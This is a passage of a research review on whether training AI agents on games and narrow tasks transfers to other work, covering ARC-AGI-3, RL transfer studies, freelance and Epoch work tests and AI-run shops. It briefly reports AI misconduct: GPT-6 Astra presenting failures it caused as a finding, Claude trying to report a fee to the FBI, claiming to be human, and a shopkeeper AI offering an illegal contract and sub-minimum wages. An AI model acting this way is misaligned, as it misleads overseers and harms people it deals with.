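The best-known game agents since then have started from pretrained models. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 2,000 publications on RL environments and describes a split in the field between a branch that builds on language models and one that focuses on agents for particular domains. In the table, only XLand's agents and AdA count as trained from scratch.

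| Agent | Starting point | Main training | Result on unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents (DeepMind, 2021) | Random settings | RL on 3.4 million generated tasks | Some reward in nearly all new XLand games |
| AdA (DeepMind, 2023) | Random settings | RL on generated tasks with hidden rules | Solved many new XLand tasks within minutes |
| SIMA 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) | The language model Gemini | Human play and RL in a range of 3D games | Did better than the first SIMA in a Viking survival game and a version of Minecraft |
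| Lumine (ByteDance, 2025) | A model trained on images and text | Human play in *Genshin Impact* | Finished a five-hour chapter of one similar game and 100 minutes of missions in another |
| NitroGen (Nvidia and others, 2025) | A pretrained image encoder | Imitation of 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 games | Up to 52% higher success than a model without that training, after practice on the new game |

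Lumine's result is impressive because it had no further training in the new games. But those games closely resembled *Genshin Impact*, with similar controls, menus and quests, and a model that can read can follow on-screen instructions in any of them. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* likewise attributes SIMA 2's progress to the reasoning abilities it gained from Gemini. NitroGen relied less on language, but it learned by copying human players' button presses across a thousand games, so it shows what a network can gain from imitation rather than from trial and error.

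None of these results separates the effects of game training from those of pretraining. To do that, researchers would need to compare each agent with the same pretrained model without the game training, in games that neither had seen.

### Can any system learn a new game as fast as a person?

In 2026 Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, argued with several colleagues that no existing system can. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, they consider three kinds of system:

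- **RL agents** overfit, and even a change of colours can defeat them.
- **Planning programs**, like those for chess, are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern games can't supply.
- **Language models** have read a great deal but have little experience of acting in games, and their successes in well-known games often depend on software that people wrote for that game.

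Togelius and his colleagues think language models program well because programming is like a game with clear rules and quick feedback, on which the models have trained extensively. The researchers propose a test of general ability in which a system has to learn any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. Popular Science quotes them as calling this a challenge "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting".

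They had good evidence for this. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius co-wrote, tested the small language model GPT-4o-mini on 118 simple arcade-style games, and the model failed most of the levels. Asked about language models' results on his benchmark, Togelius said "They absolutely suck", according to NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* *AI GameStore* (2026) came closer to the proposed test by using 100 new games modelled on ones in the Steam and App Store charts. In short episodes, the best of seven leading models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games.

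Results since then have overturned part of the argument. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the aim. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets the target as matching people's efficiency, measured in moves, in games the system has never met. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for extra moves is quadratic, so a system that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level.

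Language models did badly at first. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the official test software, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep that reasoning, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, nearly completed the benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% on the organisers' unpublished games when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December with the same kind of memory, and that the winner of a separate competition, whose winning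 entries can all run offline, scored 72.56%.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that the near-perfect figure reflects the software around the model. The software clearly matters, since the same model lost more than a third of its score without it. But as ARC Prize describes it, the software only preserves the model's own reasoning and condenses long histories. It contains nothing about the games, unlike the custom tools that Togelius and his colleagues criticised. People also remember what they were just thinking, so 99.9% seems the fairer figure to compare with human scores.

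The claim that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen is therefore no longer true, but it is still unclear how many kinds of game this success extends to. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based and has no story, no crowded 3D scenes and no opponent who acts while the model is thinking. It counts moves rather than hours, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but says the key question is how robust its ability is. The poor results in the Steam-style games date from February, before GPT-6 Astra existed, so they can't show how current models would do.

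Some of the remaining weakness may have little to do with learning. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) found that agents did worse than people mainly because they mistimed actions in real-time games and misread small items on the screen, and attributed this to the models' slow responses. A model could therefore understand a game and still fail because it reacts too slowly. Perception can be a problem even without time pressure. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as text, as closely as the spatial puzzles allowed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level.

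The argument still holds for agents trained from scratch. GPT-6 Astra read a vast amount of human writing before it played anything, and no agent trained from scratch has done anything similar across unfamiliar games. Such agents learn slowly even within a single game. Popular Science describes a curiosity-driven agent that needed about 37 hours of continuous play to finish a game, while people usually work out new mechanics in under ten hours.

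### What breadth explains

Breadth of training explains much of this history. Agents with 100 levels memorised them, agents with thousands learned to play the game, and agents with billions of tasks to draw on learned to work out new rules. Each generalised about as far as its training varied, so an agent that saw only the layout change in training could cope with new layouts but not with new rules. This fits Thorndike's and Singley and Anderson's theories, provided that the shared elements can be as abstract as "try things and remember what worked". Varied training seems to make an abstract rule work better than a memorised one.

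How far an agent generalises depends on its design as well as the breadth of its training. Better network designs generalised further from the same 500 levels of CoinRun, and AdA could not have adapted without its memory. Breadth within games also doesn't explain why people need to play so few of them. The two novices in the Pong experiment had played only 300 games of Breakout, but they had spent their lives watching things move above, below and beside one another. Doumas and colleagues gave DORA a little of this background by letting it learn relations from 300 pictures of simple objects before it played any games. It then used those relations to learn Breakout and transferred to Pong as before. People get most of their breadth of experience outside games, and so do pretrained models.

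No agent trained from scratch in ordinary games appears to have used what it learned there outside them. In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go, to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, and used the related MuZero to compress YouTube videos into about 4% less data. In both projects, however, DeepMind turned the new job into a game with its own score and trained a network on it, so it was reusing the training method rather than the skill at chess. OpenAI's robot hand and Swift did act in the physical world, but they had learned in purpose-built simulators rather than ordinary games.

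XLand's agents are the most general of those trained from scratch, but they also show that an agent would need much more than competence to act in the real world. Every task gave them a goal in a format they had learned to read, and they could only move around and handle objects in a simulated room. If someone connected AdA, one of these agents, to an email account, it would have no goal it could read and no way to send a reply.

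## Does training language models on games and narrow tasks make them better elsewhere?

Unlike AdA, a language model can read an inbox and write a reply before it is trained on any games. Its abilities already cover most subjects, so it is less obvious what further training on games or exercises could teach it that would be useful elsewhere.

### How a language model learns from its attempts

Suppose the task is to buy a particular shirt from a simulated web shop. The shop program describes the page in text, and the model writes its reasoning followed by an action, such as a search or a click. The program returns the next page, and this repeats until the model buys something or runs out of turns. The program then scores the purchase.

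The model makes several attempts at the same task, often eight. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two of the eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm makes the words in the successful attempts slightly more likely and those in the failed ones slightly less likely. Limits on the size of each update, and usually a penalty for moving away from the starting model, keep the changes small.

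Every step of a successful attempt, including the pointless ones, gets the same advantage, so the model needs many attempts to learn which steps mattered. If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same as the average and the model learns nothing, so this kind of RL can only build on something the model already does occasionally.

### From games to mathematics

Several teams have trained small language models on games and then tested them on mathematics and logic. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used two visual tasks. In Snake, the model saw a board with two snakes and named the best and worst next moves for one of them. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and judged whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built a library of over 100 kinds of automatically generated problems. They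 trained models on one category, such as games, and tested them on others.

More recent experiments used games that last many turns. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a model play noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game against itself. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, then tested it on Reasoning Gym problems, competition mathematics and software repair.

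The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training on the games. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values in its network.

| Training | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake and Rotation (Xie and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mathematics with images | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| | | Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| | | Sums about pictures of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 |
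| Text games (Stojanovski and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| | | "Cognition" puzzles | 11.6 | 24.7 |
| | | ARC grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Three games of self-play (Feng and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 10 | 20 |
| | | AMC 2023, an easier contest | 50 | 60 |
| 100 text-grid games (Creus Castanyer and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B | Reasoning Gym | 56.0 | 63.5 |
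| | | Competition mathematics | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| | | Software repair | 9.6 | 7.2 |

Stojanovski and colleagues write the algebra result as "+21.8%", but they mean percentage points. In relative terms, the score rose by 91%.

Most of the changes are positive, and some are large. But the doubled AIME score means only three more correct answers, because that contest has 30 problems. The training also rewarded more than winning. GPT-4 rated how abstract the model's reasoning was, and Feng and colleagues multiplied the advantage from each game by that rating. A win based on calculating expected values therefore counted for much more than a win based on "King beats Queen". A second rating rewarded reasoning that deepened from turn to turn. The training therefore partly selected for reasoning that would transfer. When the same model trained only on wins and losses, using an earlier method called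 SPIRAL, its AMC score fell from 50% to 45%, but its score on another set of mathematical problems rose from 24% to 42%. So the model learned something useful from wins and losses alone, but less reliably.

The Snake model's instructions also included hints written by GPT-4o, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics average from 47.7% to 49.4% with the hints, but only to 48.0% without them. The much larger gain on pictures of blocks hardly depended on the hints. In mathematics, Snake, which is played on a grid, helped more with coordinates, while Rotation helped more with angles and lengths.

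Xie and colleagues also tested their model on seven Atari games it had not trained on, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. About 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. Its score did not change in Pong and fell from 9 to 0 in Breakout.

Most of these experiments, like the early brain-training studies, lack an active control group. Creus Castanyer and colleagues included an equivalent by training one copy of the same model on 100 mathematics problems and another on 100 programming problems, using the same method as for the games. Training on games raised the model's score on Reasoning Gym by 7.4 points, to 63.5%. Mathematics raised it by about 6 points, to 62.3%, and programming by about 3, to 59.0%. Mathematics is a demanding control because Reasoning Gym includes algebra and geometry, so even a small lead over it is interesting. But each kind of training had only one run,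 and the mathematics-trained model was ahead when the models had to keep their answers short.

### From one agent task to another

The mathematics tests require a single reply, but an agent has to keep acting as the situation changes. In two studies from 2026, researchers trained language models in one environment and tested them as agents in others, and the results differed.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, used Llama-3.1-8B and four text environments:

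- **WebShop** asks the agent to find and buy a product that matches a description.
- **Sokoban** is a puzzle about pushing a box to a target on a grid, where a careless push can leave the box stuck for good.
- **ALFWorld** sets household chores, such as taking an apple from a fridge.
- **SciWorld** sets similar but longer tasks in a laboratory.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so a fall in its scores there would have been impossible to see. The team therefore prepared two starting models, one trained briefly with RL in WebShop and the other trained on recorded attempts in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, including expert demonstrations in SciWorld. The table shows the second model's success rates after 150 steps of RL in a single environment, averaged over three runs.

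| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

The figures in bold, which are for the environment each model trained in, all rose a great deal. The other 12 all fell. From the first starting model, four of the six scores in unseen environments fell, and success in WebShop dropped from 34.4% to about 15% after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban. In preliminary experiments, performance in unseen environments had also dropped as training went on.

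In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that training in one environment mostly raised scores in others. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a question-answering task with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft) or a simple grid world (BabyAI). The larger model improved on 15 of the 20 scores in unseen environments. It gained an average of 3.4 points in unseen environments and about 41 points in the environment it had trained in. The smaller model's average gains were 3.3 and 51 points.

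Individual results varied widely around these averages. After training in SearchQA, the larger model's score in WebShop rose from 28.6 to 47.1, but after training in BabyAI it fell to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think it fell because the agent had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop does not. This explanation is plausible but at best incomplete, because the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training in BabyAI.

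Both studies tested how ALFWorld training affects performance in WebShop. Llama got worse and both Qwen models got better. One likely reason is that Llama had recent WebShop training to forget and the Qwen models didn't. How Llama had learned WebShop also mattered. After training in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell by 56% for the first starting model and by only 11% for the second. Forgetting recent training can't explain every decline, though, because the first starting model had no special training in ALFWorld and its success there still fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after further training in WebShop.

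Agents can also learn a new environment without forgetting an earlier one. When Xi and colleagues fully trained an agent in WebShop and then in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Agents trained in all five environments one after another did about as well as agents trained on a mixture. Transfer within an environment was also strong. Training the larger model on only the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17 to 78.

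Neither study set out to measure disposition, since every test gave the agent a goal. The closest evidence comes from Xi and colleagues, who used GPT-5-mini to classify the agents' failures. In every setting, more than 10% of the errors involved agents that stuck with an early belief without checking it. One agent trained in ALFWorld persisted on a SearchQA question without adapting its plan, repeating nearly the same search until it failed. It is hard to know whether training caused this without the same analysis of untrained models.

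### What makes a training environment less harmful?

Liu and colleagues looked for properties that would predict how well an agent's other skills survived. They settled on two:

- **State information richness** is how much the agent has to read and sift at each step. The measure is the average number of characters in the description of the current situation.
- **Planning complexity** is how hard it is to put together a long sequence of actions that works. The measure is the average length of 128 attempts by the second starting model, with every failed attempt counted as 50 steps.

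The last column of the table gives the average fall across the three environments that each agent had not trained in.

| Training environment | Characters | Steps | Average fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 points |

The two environments that did the least damage are high on both measures, while WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld has less to read. But a good fit is easy to find with only four environments and two predictors chosen after seeing the results. The planning measure is also crude, because most attempts failed and counted as 50 steps, so it mainly reflects how often the model failed. ALFWorld's 42.0 on it is barely different from SciWorld's 43.5. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

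How much an agent loses elsewhere seems to depend on how much it has learned in its own environment, but it also depends on which environment that is. To separate the two effects, the team trained the Sokoban agent for longer, until it had gained 68 points in Sokoban, more than the ALFWorld agent's 61 in ALFWorld. The Sokoban agent's average fall elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, which was still less than the ALFWorld agent's 6.7.

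A further experiment tested richness directly by adding irrelevant text to the description in about half of the training attempts. For example, a monitor in a household room might show a page from a web shop. Compared with the same training without the extra text, 11 of 15 scores on unseen tasks were higher, 3 were lower and 1 was the same. Only one of the 15 was higher than before any RL, so the extra text mostly reduced the damage from training. It may have helped by making it harder for the model to rely on exact details of the training, as random colours and random moves did in CoinRun, rather than because reading more text is good practice.

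Written reasoning mattered more than either property in some cases. An agent trained in ALFWorld without reasoning before it acted did slightly better there than one trained with reasoning (77% success, up from 73%), but its success in WebShop was only 0.8%, down from 15.2%. Apparently an agent can learn household tasks as automatic responses that are useless for online shopping. However, the agent trained without reasoning was also tested without it, so the difference may not be due to training alone.

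### Sokoban and identical elements

Agents trained in Sokoban completed 13% of SciWorld tasks, and agents trained in ALFWorld completed 10%. The theory of identical elements seems to predict the opposite order, because ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving between rooms, opening containers and picking things up, while Sokoban has only walls, a box and a target.

Both figures are below the starting model's 18%, so both kinds of training did harm, and the comparison shows which did more. Singley and Anderson's version of the theory can explain the difference, because an old rule can trigger the wrong action in a new setting. Many things in a laboratory will trigger an agent's strong habits about cupboards and fridges, but few will trigger habits about pushing boxes across a grid. On this reading, ALFWorld does more harm because it looks more like SciWorld, and the result is consistent with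 the theory.

Liu and colleagues favour a more positive account, in which Sokoban exercises general procedures such as picking out what matters from a long description and planning several steps ahead. Thorndike had accepted by 1903 that procedures can be identical elements too. But nobody listed the procedures in each environment before the training, so this account explains the result only in hindsight. The result is also fragile, since after the longer training in Sokoban, success in SciWorld fell to 9.7%, no better than after training in ALFWorld.

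The improvement from SearchQA to WebShop is better evidence that procedures transfer. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and chose an irrelevant product. The model trained to answer questions searched for the key details and picked the right one. The tasks differ in subject matter but share the procedure of writing a good query and reading through the results. Since both are search tasks, this is fairly near transfer, and the theory would have predicted it.

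### New skill, or old skill drawn out?

Even if every positive result in this section is correct, the games may not have taught the models anything that transferred. The models had already trained on a great deal of mathematics, and narrow RL might only make them better at using what they had already learned, for instance by finishing their answers within the limit or checking each step. AI researchers call this elicitation. Similarly, a tutor could raise pupils' physics marks by teaching them to show their working and watch the clock, without teaching them any physics.

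Some of the results fit this explanation well. Before training on the text-grid games, 22.6% of the model's answers to Reasoning Gym problems hit the length limit. Afterwards only 6.5% did, and the average answer was about a third shorter. This 16-point drop is large enough to account for the whole 7.4-point gain in accuracy, though Creus Castanyer and colleagues could not establish the cause. Training on mathematics and programming also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so finishing within the limit doesn't by itself explain why the game-trained model did best.

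The algebra result is even more suggestive, because the model's score nearly doubled although Stojanovski and colleagues found that it hardly learned the games it trained on. Its progress in training levelled off early, and in a related experiment, training on some games raised its score on an unfamiliar one only from 0% to 3.3%. A better way of setting out answers could explain the algebra gain more easily than skill at the games could.

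If training elicits skills a model already has, the benefit should also depend on what the model learned in pretraining. When the same team trained two models of similar size on generated mathematics problems, Qwen's score on a standard mathematics test rose by 9.7 points, while the score of Llama, which had trained for longer, rose by only 1.1. This fits the prediction, but the models may also differ in how quickly they learn anything new.

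The Snake experiment does not fit the simplest form of the objection, that any practice in the right format would do. When Xie and colleagues repeated the training with randomly chosen moves marked as correct, the model averaged 49.4% across three groups of tests, almost the same as the original model's 49.1%. Training with the real answers raised the average to 62.3%. Teaching the model the Snake answers by imitation instead of RL lowered its mathematics score from 47.7% to 38.0%. The model evidently gained something from working out good moves for itself, but the training may only have strengthened a habit of careful reasoning that it already had.

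Chess is a useful test because language models have mostly been bad at it, so RL has less existing skill to draw out. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak at chess to start RL, so they first trained it to imitate several kinds of chess data. Three measurements taken before RL predicted how good each version would eventually be: its test score, the share of moves in its reasoning that were legal, and the quality of that reasoning as rated by another model. RL seems to have built on what the earlier training had supplied, as one would expect from the GRPO formula.

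RL improved play considerably. The models chose the best move more often and bad moves less often. They also made fewer false statements about the board, although they weren't rewarded for this. Even these gains could be elicitation, because a model that sometimes finds a good move can learn to find it more often without understanding more chess.

The chess study also shows that models can reach similar scores through different kinds of learning. Models that had first learned to name a single best move became strong through RL, but the reasoning they wrote often no longer matched the move they played. Models that had learned from sequences of several moves became about as strong, and their reasoning still led to their moves. If written reasoning carries over to other subjects, the second kind of training should transfer better. Dionisopoulos and colleagues tested only chess, so this remains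 a guess.

Which account is right may not matter much for the first of the four conditions, because a model that begins to use a dormant ability after playing games still performs better in the real world. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, a hint similarly helped students use the general's story, which they already knew. But gains from elicitation will run out once a model reliably uses everything it learned in pretraining, while gains from new general skill could keep growing as developers add more games and exercises.

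One way to tell whether training gave a model new abilities or only made it more reliable is to give the original and trained models 100 attempts at each problem. If the original model solves as many different problems as the trained one, the training only made it more reliable. Creus Castanyer and colleagues counted problems solved at least once in three attempts, and on that measure the game-trained model no longer led the mathematics-trained one (74.2% against 74.7%). Three attempts are too few to show the limits of what a model can do. Another check is whether better instructions and more room to answer would raise the original model's scores as much as the training did.

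The most direct test would use a skill that a model could not have learned in pretraining. Researchers could invent a game around an unfamiliar rule, train a model on it, and then test the model on problems in another subject that require the same rule. The control would be an identical model trained on a game without the rule. None of these teams has run that experiment.

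## How well do agents trained on artificial tasks do in real work?

A program can immediately score each attempt in WebShop, Sokoban and the other environments where researchers train language models, but for most paid work, a person has to open the files and decide whether they are worth paying for. Several groups have now tested agents by having people judge their work this way. The best agents still fail more often than they succeed, but a year ago they failed almost every time.

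### Freelance projects

The broadest test comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected jobs that freelancers had already done for paying clients, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio, data analysis and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the freelancers came from the hiring site Upwork, and the median project took 11.5 hours. The collection leaves out work that depends on dealing with the client, such as tutoring.

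An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the result with what the professional delivered. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
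| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the latest increase as proof that the model can do work no earlier model could.

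Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center found that agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely checked it critically, so it added a second agent to inspect each result as a demanding client would and send it back for revision. This improved the results, but it also means that some of the persistence came from the surrounding software rather than the model doing the job, which matters when judging whether a model's disposition carries over from training to real work.

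One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but also delivered a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. An evaluator could discover the mismatch only by opening the 3D file. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge in place of its human evaluators, the judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with the human evaluators' 6.3%. Automatic scoring, which is used in much of models' training, can therefore exaggerate how well a model would satisfy a client.

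### A research institute tests its own jobs

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, has tried to automate the work of its own staff. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

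In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to a person's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. A manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

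*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November, and again none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 had just set a record on that index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). On the work tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had in October. If the tasks in the two months were comparable, OpenAI had improved its model on benchmarks but not at this work.

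The models were weaker at some tasks than others. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, much like the overoptimistic agents in the freelance tests.

The 17 points may partly reflect luck, since they come from a single attempt at each of a few tasks. The ranking also depends on the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. It still seems safe to say that two models with the same benchmark score can differ a great deal in how well they do real work.

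### A simulated shop and a real one

Few tests allow a direct comparison between an artificial task and the real one it imitates. Shops run by language models come closest. In early 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, of the start-up Andon Labs, released Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. A formula that includes price, season and weather determines how much customers buy.

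Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But even good models had runs that collapsed. Typically, the model assumed an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and never recovered. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

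That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7, a later model, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. This was Project Vend. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Some of the trouble was familiar from the simulator. For a day or so, for instance, Claude insisted that it was a person and would deliver orders in a blue blazer and red tie. Most of the losses, however, came from mistakes that the simulation had given it no chance to make:

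- Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. Simulated customers followed a formula and couldn't haggle.
- It took up a joke request for tungsten cubes and sold them for less than they cost.
- It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Later AI-run shops did better but made new mistakes. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money, and that forcing them to follow procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, had helped a lot. But the AI shopkeeper was ready to sign an onion contract that is illegal under American law, and it offered to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. When the *Wall Street Journal* put a similar AI-run vending machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock.

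Andon Labs has since put Claude in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with human staff. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) reports that Claude dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but was slow to act because the staff handbook had dropped out of its working memory. Losing track of information was also a problem in the simulator, but there it affected only simulated stock.

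The office customers were an unusually hard test, because many were AI researchers who enjoyed trying to fool the shopkeeper. Ordinary shoppers would probably have cost it less money. But a simulation in which nobody has a reason to cheat the agent omits much of what makes business difficult. Andon Labs evidently agreed, since the second version of Vending-Bench has dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Engineers had similarly corrected the simulator used to train the racing drone Swift.

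### Hours of code, minutes of clicking

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures ability by time horizon. A model has a time horizon of five hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The best-known figures are for software, but in 2025 METR compared several fields. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites METR's finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and use a mouse than for software. At that ratio, a model with a time horizon of five hours in programming would have one of only three to eight minutes on these tasks.

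The same article gives an example from February 2026, when an Epoch researcher asked agents to copy an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack. The job is tedious and, together with the other steps of publication, takes him about two hours. Claude could not reliably copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

METR found that both kinds of time horizon were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. At that pace, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is about three years behind. Agents now seem to be catching up faster in some areas. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra, playing entirely by clicking on the screen, wins 98% of runs of the card game Slay the Spire at its basic difficulty, whereas models six months earlier had struggled to win at all.

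Outside software, the time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of its difficulty for a model. In the freelance tests, models did not succeed less often on projects that take people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of answering an email, which takes a person a few minutes but which a model often can't do because it lacks information about what the recipient wants or what was said in an earlier conversation.

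Benchmark results are uneven too. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that the model is ahead of Fable 5.1 in math and behind it in software engineering. All this counts against the view that agency is a single general ability that needs only a better model of its surroundings. The same agent can carry out a long plan in code and fail to navigate a menu, though some of these failures are in perception rather than planning.

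### How fast is the gap closing?

The clearest comparison uses GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from many occupations. The tasks imitate real jobs but come with clear instructions and everything needed to do them. GPT-5.2 matched experts on GDPval around the end of 2025, but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects to a professional standard. If matching experts means doing at least as well as they do half the time, Fable 5.2 nearly matches them on the freelance projects, about a year later. The two collections cover different occupations, so a year is only a rough estimate of the lag.

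Epoch's results also show rapid progress. In February, AI failed all three tasks that an Epoch researcher gave it, and he estimated a 5% to 10% chance that it would succeed at each by the end of the year. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. A month later, Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on the remaining tasks.

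Agents still do much better in games than in real work. GPT-6 Astra almost completed the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, but it matched the professional on only about a fifth of the freelance projects.

### Transfer or practice?

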